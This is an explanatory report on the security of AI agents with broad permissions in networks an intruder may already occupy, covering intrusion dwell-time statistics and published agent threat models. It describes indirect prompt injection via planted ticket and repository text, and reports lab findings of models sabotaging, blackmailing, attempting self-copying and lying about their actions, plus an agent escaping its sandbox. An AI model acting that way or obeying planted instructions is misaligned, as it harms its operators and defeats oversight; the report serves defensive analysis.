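# Security of AI agents with broad system access in networks that may already be compromised

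## What are AI agents with broad access, and what is a persistent intruder?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and memory that takes actions towards a goal with little human intervention. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write software and keep servers running, and often give these agents standing permission to read files, run commands and change internal systems. A persistent intruder is an attacker who has gained access to a network and tries to keep that access without being noticed, sometimes for months or years. An organisation may therefore install an agent in a network that an intruder entered months earlier.

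### How an agent is built

Tarnbrook Freight is a fictional haulage company with 900 staff and about 300 servers. Employees file tickets when something breaks, and the company's maintenance agent reads the tickets, changes settings on the servers and deploys code. Real agents do work of this kind. In its documentation for developers, Microsoft lists scheduled maintenance and the management of infrastructure among the jobs of autonomous agents. A US government cybersecurity centre, on the project page NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives deploying code to production as its example of the actions that enterprises now want from AI. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's current name for AI.)

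*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre co-wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as having a model, tools, data sources, memory and triggers. Some agents can also start sub-agents.

The model interprets the situation and decides what to do next, but it only takes in and produces text, so it cannot act on a server by itself. Software around the model reads its output, runs any tool the output calls for, and feeds the result back as text. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent as receiving instructions, fetching further context based on them, processing that context, possibly acting, and returning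 a response. The agent may fetch more context many times before it finishes.

A tool is a function that the agent can call. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Tarnbrook's agent has a perception tool for the ticket system and action tools for the servers. Tools also differ in how much they let the agent do. One tool might only send payments in a single currency, whereas a tool that controls a web browser or runs arbitrary code lets the agent do nearly anything a person could do at that computer.

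Data sources are whatever the agent reads while it works, such as tickets, manuals, server logs and web pages. Much of the trouble with agents arises because the model receives this data in the same stream of text as its instructions, with nothing that reliably marks where the instructions end and the data begin.

Memory carries information from one task to the next. After a repair, Tarnbrook's agent might store a note that a certain server needs a restart after every update. Such notes are part of the agent state, which is the stored memory, instructions and configuration that shape what an agent does later. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, treats an agent's goal and its record of progress as separate parts, because an attacker who alters either one can redirect the agent even when its model is untouched and reasoning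 normally.

A trigger is a condition that starts the agent, such as a new ticket, an alarm or a scheduled time, so nobody needs to be at a keyboard. Sub-agents are agents that the main agent starts to do part of a job. For example, one might search the logs while another tests a fix. If the main agent accepts their results without checking them, a fault in any sub-agent can affect the main agent's work.

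### Where an agent's permissions come from

Microsoft distinguishes three arrangements for agents. An assistive agent acts for a signed-in user, using permissions the user has delegated to it. An autonomous agent has its own identity in the company's directory and signs in as itself. In the third arrangement, an agent can have its own user account, with a mailbox and calendar, in addition to its identity, so that it can use systems that accept only user accounts.

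NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on public comments about the concept paper, describes people handing their own passwords to agents, or running an agent on their own computer under their own account. The agent can then do whatever the person can do, and the records no longer show which of them did it.

Much of an agent's access comes from access tokens, which are digital credentials that let software act on a system without anyone entering a password each time. Tarnbrook's agent presents one to the deployment system whenever it releases code. In Microsoft's scheme, a token can name the agent as its subject, or it can name a user and record that the agent is acting for that user. Many tokens in wider use aren't tied to a particular holder, so the system accepts them from anyone. NIST warns that people often leave long-lived keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and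 logs. Anyone who finds an agent's token there can use the agent's permissions without access to the agent itself.

Least privilege is an old security rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. Under that rule, Tarnbrook's agent, given a ticket about the payroll server, would have access only to that server, and only until the ticket closed. An agent has broad access when its standing permissions go well beyond what its current task needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations never to grant such access, mentions a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Tarnbrook's agent has administrator rights on all 300 servers at all times, although a typical ticket concerns one of them.

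Carelessness explains some of this, but probably not all. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Companies buy agents so they don't have to spell out every step in advance, and the easiest way to make that work is to give the agent all the access it might need.

The available figures only indirectly measure how common such agents are. Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, tracked 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total tool use, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a computer or a browser. Stein measured use by downloads, so the study does not show how often agents called the tools, or with what permissions. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people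 in 97 countries in May and June 2026. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, the highest share for any business function, and 10% in software engineering.

Neither source covers standing permissions, but an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly cites two vendor surveys that do. CyberArk surveyed 500 US security practitioners in January 2026, and 91% said at least half of their organisation's privileged access was always on. In a survey by Delinea, 74% of organisations considered standing access for AI agents and other non-human accounts necessary to keep their systems running. Both companies sell products for managing access, so they benefit if the problem looks large. Even allowing for that, agents with broad access seem to be ordinary in companies that use agents for IT work.

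### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages. The main ones are entering the network, spreading through it, keeping access and acting on the attacker's goal, though frameworks such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, use finer divisions.

An attacker may gain entry, the first foothold in a network, by exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing program, signing in with a stolen password, deceiving an employee or coming in through a supplier. Software flaws accounted for 31% of entries in the latest edition of Verizon's annual breach study, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time (Verizon, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026).

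The first machine seldom holds what the attacker wants, so the attacker tries to spread by looking for passwords, tokens and connections that lead to other machines, and for accounts with more rights. To keep access, the attacker prepares other ways back in, such as a spare account or a program that starts itself at intervals, in case the defenders close the original one. The attacker then acts on the goal of the intrusion, which may be to copy data, alter records or demand a ransom. These stages overlap in practice, and an attacker may repeat them several times.

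One case from June 2026 contains all four. O'Reilly describes a ransomware operation that researchers at the security company Sysdig documented and named JADEPUFFER. The attacker entered through a server whose owner had never installed a fix available since April 2025, and spread from there to a production database and a second server that held configuration records. The attacker also collected keys for AI and cloud services, installed a recurring task to keep contact, and finally encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. An AI agent carried out most of the steps after a human operator had set up the infrastructure and supplied credentials from an earlier breach. The agent was the attacker's own tool, not a victim's agent that an intruder had redirected.

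A persistent intruder tries to stay in the third stage undetected for as long as possible, whereas a ransomware attacker has to reveal the attack to demand payment. One example of a persistent intruder is someone who uses a former employee's account to copy a manufacturer's design files every month for two years. Defenders measure such stays by dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's first access and the detection of the intrusion. Published dwell times range from days to years.

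### When the agent arrives second

An intruder broke into Tarnbrook's network through a server that had missed an update, eight months before the company installed its agent. The intruder reached several other systems and left more than one way back in. Nobody at Tarnbrook knows this. On the agent's first day of operation, the intrusion is about 240 days old, but its dwell time can't be measured until someone detects it.

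The central problem is that an agent's safety depends on the systems it reads from and runs on, and the defender may not know when those systems are compromised. Tarnbrook can test a well-behaved model for weeks and still learn little about who else can write to the ticket system. Baek and colleagues make the general point that an agent's security depends on the robustness of its model and also on the integrity of its goals, stored state, permissions, tools and operating environment. At Tarnbrook, an intruder may already control several of these.

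Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent treats them as its own orders. For example, a ticket about a faulty printer might include a sentence telling the agent to do something unrelated to printers. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only the ability to write something it will read. An intruder inside the network can often write in places that outsiders cannot.

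The machines an agent runs on are a separate exposure. They hold its software, state and access tokens, and an attacker who controls one of them may not need to persuade the model to do anything, because they can change the stored instructions or steal the tokens directly.

In many of these cases the agent becomes a confused deputy, a program that somebody tricks into using its legitimate authority for them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an agent that installs security updates and can write almost anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious insider with no special rights asks it to apply an update and, in the same request, to clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow both. So an agent's value to an intruder depends on what the agent can do that the intruder can't. An intruder who can only file tickets could gain a great deal from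 the maintenance agent, but one who is already an administrator on all of Tarnbrook's servers gains little.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and belong within existing security frameworks, and NIST regards many of the identity problems around agents as ones the field has had for decades. This seems right for stolen tokens and excessive permissions, since an ordinary maintenance script with administrator rights on 300 servers would be dangerous too. But a script follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, however friendly or urgent the wording of a ticket, while an agent works out what to do partly from that wording. This is why people find agents useful, but it also lets an intruder who can edit text influence an agent's actions in a way that a fixed script would not allow.

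How bad Tarnbrook's position is depends on what we assume about the intruder. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker is assumed to be able to do, what is trusted and what needs protection. In its threat model, Tarnbrook might assume that an attacker can write tickets but cannot alter the server that hosts the agent, trust that server, and list the deployment system as what needs protection. These assumptions are reasonable for a clean network, but here an intruder may already be able to alter the server, and the company has no easy way to check.

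Containment means limiting what an intruder or a redirected agent can reach or damage. If Tarnbrook split its servers into groups and let the agent into one group at a time, a bad ticket about the warehouse could not lead it to change payroll. Provenance tracking means recording which sources contributed to a piece of data or an action, so that untrusted origins stay visible. The record of a configuration change would then show that it came from a ticket and whose account filed that ticket. Booth and colleagues want such records for both prompts and data sources, so that a policy check can use them before the agent acts.

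If Tarnbrook finds its intruder, it will need an eviction, which means removing the intruder and every way back in that the intruder has left. Deleting the malicious program from the first server is not an eviction if a spare account survives elsewhere. The company will also want a recovery point, an earlier saved state of a system that it restores because it believes that state is clean. For a server that was running before the break-in, a nine-month-old backup might do. The agent has no such backup, because every saved copy of its memory and configuration was made after the break-in. Tarnbrook could rebuild the agent from scratch and lose what the agent has learned about the servers, or keep the agent's notes and try to work out which of them to believe.

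## How long do intruders stay undetected in large networks?

Most organisations that find an intruder do so within a few weeks of the intruder's arrival, but some intruders have gone unnoticed for two, five or nearly ten years. Published dwell times cover only discovered intrusions, and most come from companies that sell help with break-ins. Long stays matter more than typical ones to an organisation about to install an agent, because a longer stay is more likely to include the day of installation.

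### Dwell times in 2025

The most widely quoted figures are in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for clients, spent more than 500,000 hours on such investigations in 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Half of the intrusions were therefore discovered within about two weeks, but the median doesn't show how long the other half lasted.

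Spies and North Korean IT workers stayed much longer, each with a median of 122 days. These IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, so they don't have to break in because the employer gives them an account. The longest stays involved BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an attacker back into a machine) that intruders install on network equipment, and lasted a mean of 393 days. A few very long cases can raise a mean a great deal, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the medians.

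Organisations were the first to find evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outsider notified them in 34% of cases, and the attacker did in 14%. The attacker's share was 44% in ransomware cases, because a ransom demand reveals the intrusion. An article on longform.social gives the median time to discovery in 2025 as nine days when organisations found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider notified them.

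In 2024 those medians were ten and 26 days, according to Google Cloud, so each fell by a day while the overall median rose by three. This can happen because the overall median isn't an average of the group medians, and intrusions that the attackers themselves revealed may have lasted longer. Still, the discrepancy is a reason not to conclude much from a three-day change.

Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to a larger number of espionage and North Korean cases, and espionage groups did grow from 8% to 16% of the attacker groups it observed. Kutscher (2026), the head of its consulting business, writes in *M-Trends 2026* that the rise probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. Both explanations could be true. If the change in cases explains the rise, spies may have stayed no longer in 2025 than in 2024. The figures on attacker groups support this explanation directly,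 whereas the evidence for greater skill comes mostly from individual cases.

### The fall from 416 days

Mandiant's series began in 2011 with a median of 416 days undetected, according to RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before*. Later values appear in SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an older SecurityWeek article, and pieces by Bisson (2018) and Security Intelligence.

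| Year | Global median dwell time (days) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | RSA Conference |
| 2014 | 205 | SecurityWeek |
| 2015 | 146 | SecurityWeek |
| 2016 | 99 | Bisson |
| 2017 | 101 | Bisson |
| 2018 | 78 | SecurityWeek |
| 2019 | 56 | SecurityWeek |
| 2020 | 24 | SecurityWeek |
| 2021 | 21 | SecurityWeek |
| 2022 | 16 | Security Intelligence |
| 2023 | 10 | SecurityWeek |
| 2024 | 11 | SecurityWeek |
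| 2025 | 14 | SecurityWeek |

The median time that intruders stayed undetected in 2025 was about a thirtieth of what it was in 2011. Some of this drop must be real progress, because organisations now monitor their machines far more closely. But the drop doesn't mean that every kind of intruder has become thirty times easier to find.

Ransomware became more common during the same years, and ransomware attackers reveal themselves quickly. SecurityWeek reports that in the cases Mandiant investigated between October 2020 and December 2021, the median time ransomware intrusions went undetected was four days in the Americas and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. More such cases lower the overall median even if investigators find spies no sooner. In the same investigations, 8% of intrusions had lasted more than a year and a half. Those cases alone add at least 44 days to the mean, about twice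 the overall median of 21 days.

The median can also rise because detection has improved. In 2017 it rose from 99 to 101 days overall, and from 106 to 175 days in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Stuart McKenzie, a Mandiant executive whom Bisson quotes, explained that investigators had uncovered more old intrusions that had been active for several hundred days.

### Other companies' figures

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. The median dwell time was three days overall, two days for clients whose networks Sophos was already monitoring, and five days for organisations that called it in to respond to an incident. In this last group, cases without ransomware had a median of six days.

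Most of these organisations are small. About 84% have fewer than 1,000 employees, and more than half have 250 or fewer, so Tarnbrook, with 900 staff, would be one of the bigger clients. A ministry or a bank with tens of thousands of machines has many more places for an intruder to hide, so three days is probably a poor guide to how long intruders stay undetected there. Even a short stay can do harm. In the Sophos cases, attackers typically took data about three days after the attack began, and victims typically didn't detect the attack until two hours after that.

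Sophos describes its three-day median as a decrease, although Sophos (2025) gave a median of two days for the year before. The median did fall from seven days to five among organisations that called Sophos in. Clients under continuous monitoring make up 69% of the latest cases, so the overall median depends heavily on their share of the cases.

Kaspersky's *Anatomy of a Cyber World* (2026) gives a very different picture. It sorts the attacks that the company's response team investigated in 2025 into three groups by duration. About half (50.9%) ended within hours or days, with a median of less than one day. Another 16.1% took weeks, with a median of 19 days. The remaining 33.0% lasted a month or more, with a median of 108 days, and the attackers alternated between active and inactive periods. Kaspersky measures "attack duration", which may not match dwell time exactly. Its clients also differ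 in location from those of American firms, with the largest share, about 35%, in Russia and other former Soviet states.

A third of attacks lasted over a month, far more than one would guess from the Sophos median. The share was similar in 2024, at 35.2% (Kaspersky, 2025). However, the median length of these long attacks was 253 days in 2024 and more than halved the next year. It's hard to tell whether defenders improved that much or whether the median varies widely because it is based on a limited number of cases.

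Palo Alto Networks, another large security company, has also seen intruders go undetected for less time. In cases handled by its response team, Unit 42, the median was 26.5 days in 2021, 13 in 2023 and seven in 2024, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025).

These datasets mostly describe organisations that had a reason to call for help or were paying somebody to watch their networks. Kaspersky's *Missed incidents, persistent threats, and response gaps* comes closer to describing companies that suspect nothing. It draws on compromise assessments, in which specialists search a whole network for signs of intruders. More than half of the clients asked for a general audit, and only 17% asked because of a recent incident. Of everything the searches found in 2025, 30.8% had been there for over three months, and the oldest find was about four years old.

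Kaspersky also counts dormant malware and leaked passwords, so not every find was an active intruder. Its more alarming figure of 52% is hard to use because Kaspersky defines it in two ways, in one place as the share of serious finds that were more than three months old and in another as the share of finds more than three months old that were serious.

In May 2025, Kaspersky's specialists found files from June and July 2021 on three of a company's domain controllers, the servers that manage its accounts and logins. The files belonged to a campaign that hijacks computers to produce cryptocurrency and spread through a flaw for which a fix had existed since March 2017. This was ordinary crime that showed little of the patience or skill people associate with government hackers, but it went on for four years because the company had no proper monitoring and nobody looked for intruders.

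### The longest recent cases

In June 2026 the security company Sygnia described an intrusion by Velvet Ant, a group it links to China. According to The Hacker News (2026), Sygnia found traces from as early as 2016 in a part of the victim's network with no direct internet connection. Muncaster (2026) reports in *AI Autopsy* that the victim was an unnamed operator of critical national infrastructure.

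*Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how the attackers started from internet-facing systems and then moved across the wider network. They reached the isolated part through a web server. There they replaced the programs that control logins to Linux machines with altered copies. Some copies accepted a secret password, and others recorded employees' names and passwords as they logged in. The activity looked like normal administration, according to The Hacker News, and resetting passwords did little good while the altered programs remained.

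This case is a reason to doubt that a network is clean just because it is isolated. Velvet Ant's victim had cut off the most obvious route for an attacker, but employees and administrators still needed a way in, and the attackers found one too. In 2025, Sygnia reported a similar pattern for a group it calls Fire Ant, which it also links to China. Fire Ant worked from network appliances and virtualisation hosts (machines that each run many virtual servers), and reached systems that their owners believed were isolated.

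On 18 November 2026, the Bulgarian government disclosed a five-year intrusion into its databases. Attackers accessed tens of millions of pages of documents across a wide range of these databases, according to The Straits Times' *Bulgaria uncovers five-year cyberespionage operation* (2026). They had access from 2021 until August 2026, when a new national monitoring system flagged unusual activity, according to ThreatRoundup's *Spies Spent Five Years Inside Bulgaria's Government, Taking 130 GB* (2026). The documents reportedly include cabinet papers and correspondence between ministries.

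The attackers took at least 130 gigabytes, and *Bulgaria Disrupts Five-Year Cyberespionage Operation* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives the same total. Spread evenly over five years, that is about 70 megabytes a day, roughly what a few minutes of video would use. The attackers may well have copied most of it in bursts, but an attacker willing to steal slowly need not add much to the large volume of traffic a government already produces.

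The third case ended earlier but became public in October 2026. The Russian security company Solar found intruders in the network of a healthcare organisation in December 2025 and traced the first signs of them to early 2024. The Hacker News' *Hackers Hid Vasilek Backdoor in VMware Tools During 2-Year Russian Healthcare Intrusion* (2026) names the Cyber Partisans, an activist group that has attacked industrial companies and government agencies in Russia and Belarus.

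The intruders disguised their program as part of legitimate software on the organisation's servers, and the program opened one of its outside connections for only an hour a week. They destroyed nothing, unlike in the group's earlier attacks. Solar hypothesises that the access was too valuable to waste, because the organisation had trusted connections to many subsidiary medical institutions. Intruders can use such connections to enter other networks, and a destructive attack would end that opportunity.

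In February 2024, US cybersecurity and intelligence agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a group they attribute to the Chinese state, had kept access to the networks of some American infrastructure operators for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis and had little interest in ordinary espionage.

### What the long stays have in common

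Many intruders who stay undetected for a long time hide on devices that nobody monitors. Companies usually watch laptops and servers with endpoint detection software, which runs on each machine and reports suspicious behaviour. Routers, firewalls and virtualisation hosts often can't run it. BRICKSTORM's operators and Fire Ant both chose such equipment. In earlier intrusions, Velvet Ant used load balancers (devices that distribute traffic among servers) and network switches. Mandiant adds that companies often install these devices and then forget them, so some are missing from the inventory.

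In Mandiant's experience, intruders who stay for more than a year also often prefer real accounts to custom malware, as Volt Typhoon did. With an administrator's stolen password, an intruder can do what administrators do every day. Kaspersky found remote management tools in every assessment that uncovered an incident, and its analysts often saw legitimate maintenance that resembled an attacker's movement through the network. Defenders therefore can't interpret a record of a tool's use unless they know who normally uses it and from where.

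Some intruders also hide evidence. Mandiant describes groups that clear system logs and disguise changes to files, which can make it nearly impossible to reconstruct what they took. The US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon selectively deleted logs. The Hacker News reports that the Cyber Partisans have cleared logs in other attacks, though this doesn't establish that they did so in the healthcare network.

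The Bulgarian case can't support any of these generalisations yet. The government has published no technical findings, and ThreatRoundup reports that the attackers' identity, their entry route and the affected systems are still unknown. In the other two recent cases, Solar doesn't know how the intruders got into the healthcare network, and Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years* notes that Sygnia's report leaves out how Velvet Ant first gained access. Evidence of the initial intrusion may no longer exist after two, five or ten years.

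### What the figures leave out

Velvet Ant was inside the network for much of the period in which the published median stay fell from 99 days to ten, but no statistic included its stay until it was discovered. Such cases count towards the year of discovery. Nobody knows how many similar intrusions are still going on. The undiscovered ones are probably longer on average than the discovered ones, because the intruders who are easiest to find are found first.

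The samples are also not random selections of large networks, so they don't establish how long intruders stay in large networks generally. Mandiant's figures cover organisations that could pay to hire it and usually suspected that something was wrong. A company that never suspects an intrusion does not appear in any of the datasets. Comparing the datasets gives some idea of how much this selection matters. The median time undetected was three days among Sophos's mostly small clients and 14 days among Mandiant's, in largely the same period.

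Ransomware affects median dwell times more in some datasets than in others. Encrypted files prompted 33.1% of the requests to Kaspersky's response team, so quick, noisy attacks strongly influence its figures. Ransomware made up only 13% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to longform.social. Even if all of those cases were shorter than the median, excluding them would move the median to the case now at about the 57th percentile, which would probably add some days but not months. Ransomware therefore explains less of Mandiant's current figure than people sometimes suggest, even if it explains a good part of the earlier fall.

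Missing logs can hide how long an intruder has been in a network. Investigators date a break-in from the oldest trace they can find, and many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. Sophos found firewalls that kept theirs for seven days by default, and in some cases for only 24 hours. Suppose Tarnbrook keeps 90 days of logs and discovers its intruder on the agent's first day of operation, when the intrusion is about 240 days old. The logs from the first 150 days are gone. Unless an older trace survives elsewhere, such as the date on a file, investigators can establish only that the intruder has been there for at least 90 days. Keeping logs for longer would help in future cases.

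Investigators can also overestimate how long an intruder stayed. A malicious file from 2021 shows that somebody put it there in 2021, but not that anyone has used it since. Investigators may also mistake the traces of separate intruders for one long stay. ThreatRoundup reports that Bulgaria's minister for digital transformation said "several international hacker groups" were involved, so no single group may have stayed for the whole five years. That might not reassure the defender much, because the network was open to somebody throughout.

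Dwell time is measured only up to detection, but the danger to an agent continues until the organisation has removed the intruder. Finding one intruder also does not rule out others. When clients asked Kaspersky for a search after dealing with a known incident, 40.7% of the findings were serious, a higher proportion than for any other kind of request. The published figures probably understate how long intruders are present, by an unknown amount.

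### Why an agent is likelier to meet a long-staying intruder

The median dwell time would mislead a company that used it to judge its risk on the day it installs an agent, even if every dwell time were measured accurately. For example, suppose that 100 intrusions begin in a group of companies each year, evenly spread through the year. In 80 of them the intruder stays for 8 days, and in the other 20 for 122 days. An intrusion-day is one day on which one intruder is present.

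| Length of stay | Intrusions per year | Intrusion-days | Intrusions under way on an average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 80 | 640 | 1.8 |
| 122 days | 20 | 2,440 | 6.7 |
| All | 100 | 3,080 | 8.4 |

The median stay is 8 days because most intrusions are short. The mean is 30.8 days (3,080 intrusion-days divided by 100 intrusions). Only a fifth of the intrusions are long, but they account for 2,440 of the 3,080 intrusion-days, or 79%.

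If one of these companies installs an agent on a random day and an intruder is present, there is a 79% chance that the intruder is a long-staying one, because long intrusions account for that share of all the days with an intruder. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. Similarly, someone who visits a hospital ward on a random afternoon meets mostly long-stay patients, even though most of the people admitted during the year went home after a night or two.

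In general, the chance that an agent is installed during a given intrusion is proportional to the intrusion's length. If L is the length of a stay, the average length of the stays under way when agents are installed is the mean of L² divided by the mean of L. In the example, this is 98 days, more than three times the ordinary mean and twelve times the median. A random day is also equally likely to fall anywhere within a stay, so when an agent is installed during a 122-day intrusion, the intruder has, on average, already had 61 days to explore the network and has another 61 before anyone notices.

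Real data suggest the same. Kaspersky's response cases fall into three groups. If every attack lasted as long as its group's median, with one day assumed for the shortest group, the attacks that lasted a month or more would account for roughly 90% of all attack-days, although they are only a third of the attacks. This crude estimate may well be too low, because a few very long cases usually lift the mean above the median in groups like these.

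Undiscovered intrusions could matter even more. Adding a single ten-year stay to the invented example would leave the median at 8 days, but that one intrusion would contribute about 3,650 intrusion-days, more than the other 100 together.

New short intrusions keep starting while an agent runs, so in the example about three-quarters of the intrusions that overlap with an agent's first year are short. Long intrusions still account for 79% of the days on which an agent and an intruder share a network. Which figure matters more depends on what the intruder needs. Stealing an exposed access token might take minutes, so an eight-day stay is more than enough. Learning which tickets the agent reads and how it responds to them would presumably take longer.

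The calculation also assumes that the day a company installs an agent is unrelated to its security. A company that searches its network thoroughly before the installation will remove some intruders, and one that rushes an agent into a neglected network may do worse than the example. Above all, length bias affects which intruder an agent is likely to meet, but not how often agents meet one. If the 100 intrusions were spread over 10,000 companies, only about eight companies would have an intruder on any given day. The real proportion for large networks is unknown, and dwell times alone are not enough to calculate it.

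## What do published threat models assume the attacker can do?

Most threat models published for AI agents in 2026 assume an attacker who can feed text to the agent but cannot access the machine it runs on. Some assume the attacker controls the agent's whole process or its tools. Only a few include an attacker who controls the host, meaning the computer and operating system the agent runs on. A persistent intruder may well control the host before the agent is deployed.

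### Attackers who can only write what the agent reads

In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) studies agents with high privileges on cloud servers. Goel assumes that the agents are "benign but fallible", so they follow their instructions but can misread a request or act on hostile text. In this model, attackers can only write things the agent will read, such as a comment in a code repository, and cannot change the agent's code or the infrastructure. Goel also assumes that the infrastructure works as designed, so any harm comes from how the agent uses it.

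Even this attacker can succeed without any flaw in the infrastructure. Goel built a small agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and gave it tools for files, shell commands, web requests and deployment. Without defences, it followed instructions planted in repository files in nine of ten runs. The sample is small and OpenAI has since replaced the model, so the result is a poor guide to how often today's agents would do the same.

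Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, describes a similar attacker for agents on supercomputers. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The agent reads a log in which an attacker has planted an instruction, then reads data from project B. The user belongs to both projects, so the account is allowed to do this and the system records nothing unusual. Li calls this a hijacked authorised agent. The agent has stayed within the account's permissions but gone outside the task, and ordinary access controls do not record what the task was.

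Li lists five footholds for such an attacker: influence over a scientific file, a job's output, a tool's description or results, shared storage, or another agent. Most have counterparts at Tarnbrook, where an intruder with one employee's password can file tickets and an intruder who controls a server can write to its logs. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) calls people in this position "untrusted-but-admitted", because the agent's owner lets their content in without trusting them. The attacker doesn't need much knowledge either. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker doesn't know what task the user has set.

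These models therefore fit an intruder with limited access better than they first seem to. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) states their limiting assumption most briefly: the adversary "controls content, not code". After eight months, Tarnbrook's intruder probably controls some content and some code.

### Attackers who have taken over the agent's process

In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system for agents and assume a much stronger attacker, who can already run any code inside the agent's process and is trying to break out of it. They therefore don't have to predict which injections a language model will resist. They trust components outside the agent: the processor's isolation features, a very small kernel (the core of an operating system), the cryptography, and the management plane, through which administrators set policies and give approvals.

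*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) gives the attacker similar powers, "as if a prompt injection had succeeded completely". The attacker also knows the security policy and may have planted files in the agent's workspace before the session starts. This is close to Tarnbrook's situation, where the intruder arrived first, but here arriving first only lets the attacker plant files. The paper assumes that the kernel, the operator who writes the policy and the person who approves the agent's requests remain trustworthy. It also leaves out cases where a misleading description persuades that person to approve something harmful.

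*SideKernel* (2026) describes a sandbox, an isolated environment, for coding agents on Mac computers. Its threat model treats the agent as the adversary, whatever the reason for its hostility, and covers only attacks from the sandbox on the host. A sandbox that contains a hijacked agent does little to stop an intruder who already controls the host from reading the agent's memory or replacing its instructions.

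### Attackers who have corrupted the agent's tools

An agent also depends on a supply chain, the outside code, models and services that go into it. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), which analyzes an agent that people run on their own machines, profiles one attacker who supplies hostile content and another who attacks through the supply chain. The supply-chain attacker distributes plugins with hidden malicious functions or compromises a public package repository, and may be able to run code inside the plugin environment. The paper assumes that neither attacker can bypass the host's authentication or compromise the trusted computing base, the components whose failure would undermine the security of the whole system.

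*Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that the attacker publishes a harmful skill, a package of code and instructions for a particular job, on a public marketplace. This attacker knows the original skill thoroughly but doesn't know which agent will run it or what the user will ask for. An intruder who altered one of Tarnbrook's own deployment tools would have only Tarnbrook as a target and months to learn how it works. Supply-chain threat models cover the kind of damage such an intruder could do, but they assume an attacker who knows much less about the target.

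### When the agent is the insider risk

An agent can also do harm without any attacker. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that the US government should treat AI models in sensitive posts as it treats employees who might betray or damage their organisation.

Their argument applies the official definition of insider risk to AI. Under that definition, an insider has authorised access and takes actions that can damage national security, either intentionally or by mistake. AI models now have such access. The US military runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has reached over 1.3 million users. In laboratory tests, models have also taken potentially damaging actions, including sabotage, blackmail and attempts to copy themselves elsewhere, and some have lied about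 what they did. Most insider programmes define an insider as a person, so on this argument they do not cover AI.

The evidence for access is stronger than the evidence for harmful action. The paper says that behaviour in adversarial tests need not carry over to deployment, and it cites only occasional anomalies outside the laboratory. Its claim that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind also seems too strong. An organisation can test a model in thousands of situations before giving it access, which it can't do with a new employee. But a flaw that the tests miss is present in every copy of the model.

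Tarnbrook would therefore still have reason to watch the agent after evicting the intruder. The official definition is also wide enough to cover an agent that an intruder has redirected, because an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

### What counts as a control incident

In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA (the National Security Agency) and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) define a control incident narrowly, as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it.

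In a footnote, the agencies count an agent's action as instructed if it results from an injected prompt or a backdoor deliberately built into its model, and they don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. Calling the action "instructed" is odd, since the operator never gave the instruction. The term makes more sense beside a second footnote, which says that a control incident starts with an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident harms or threatens computers or data. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and evaluate advanced agents, and they need a category for agents that exceed their task on their own. *SideKernel* mentions a likely example, in which an OpenAI agent system escaped its sandbox and inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

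If Tarnbrook's agent switches off logging on a server unprompted, to finish a repair faster, this could be a control incident. If it does so because of a hidden instruction in a ticket, this is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. If the hidden instruction was for something else and the agent switched off logging on its own initiative, the definition of a control incident would seem to cover that step.

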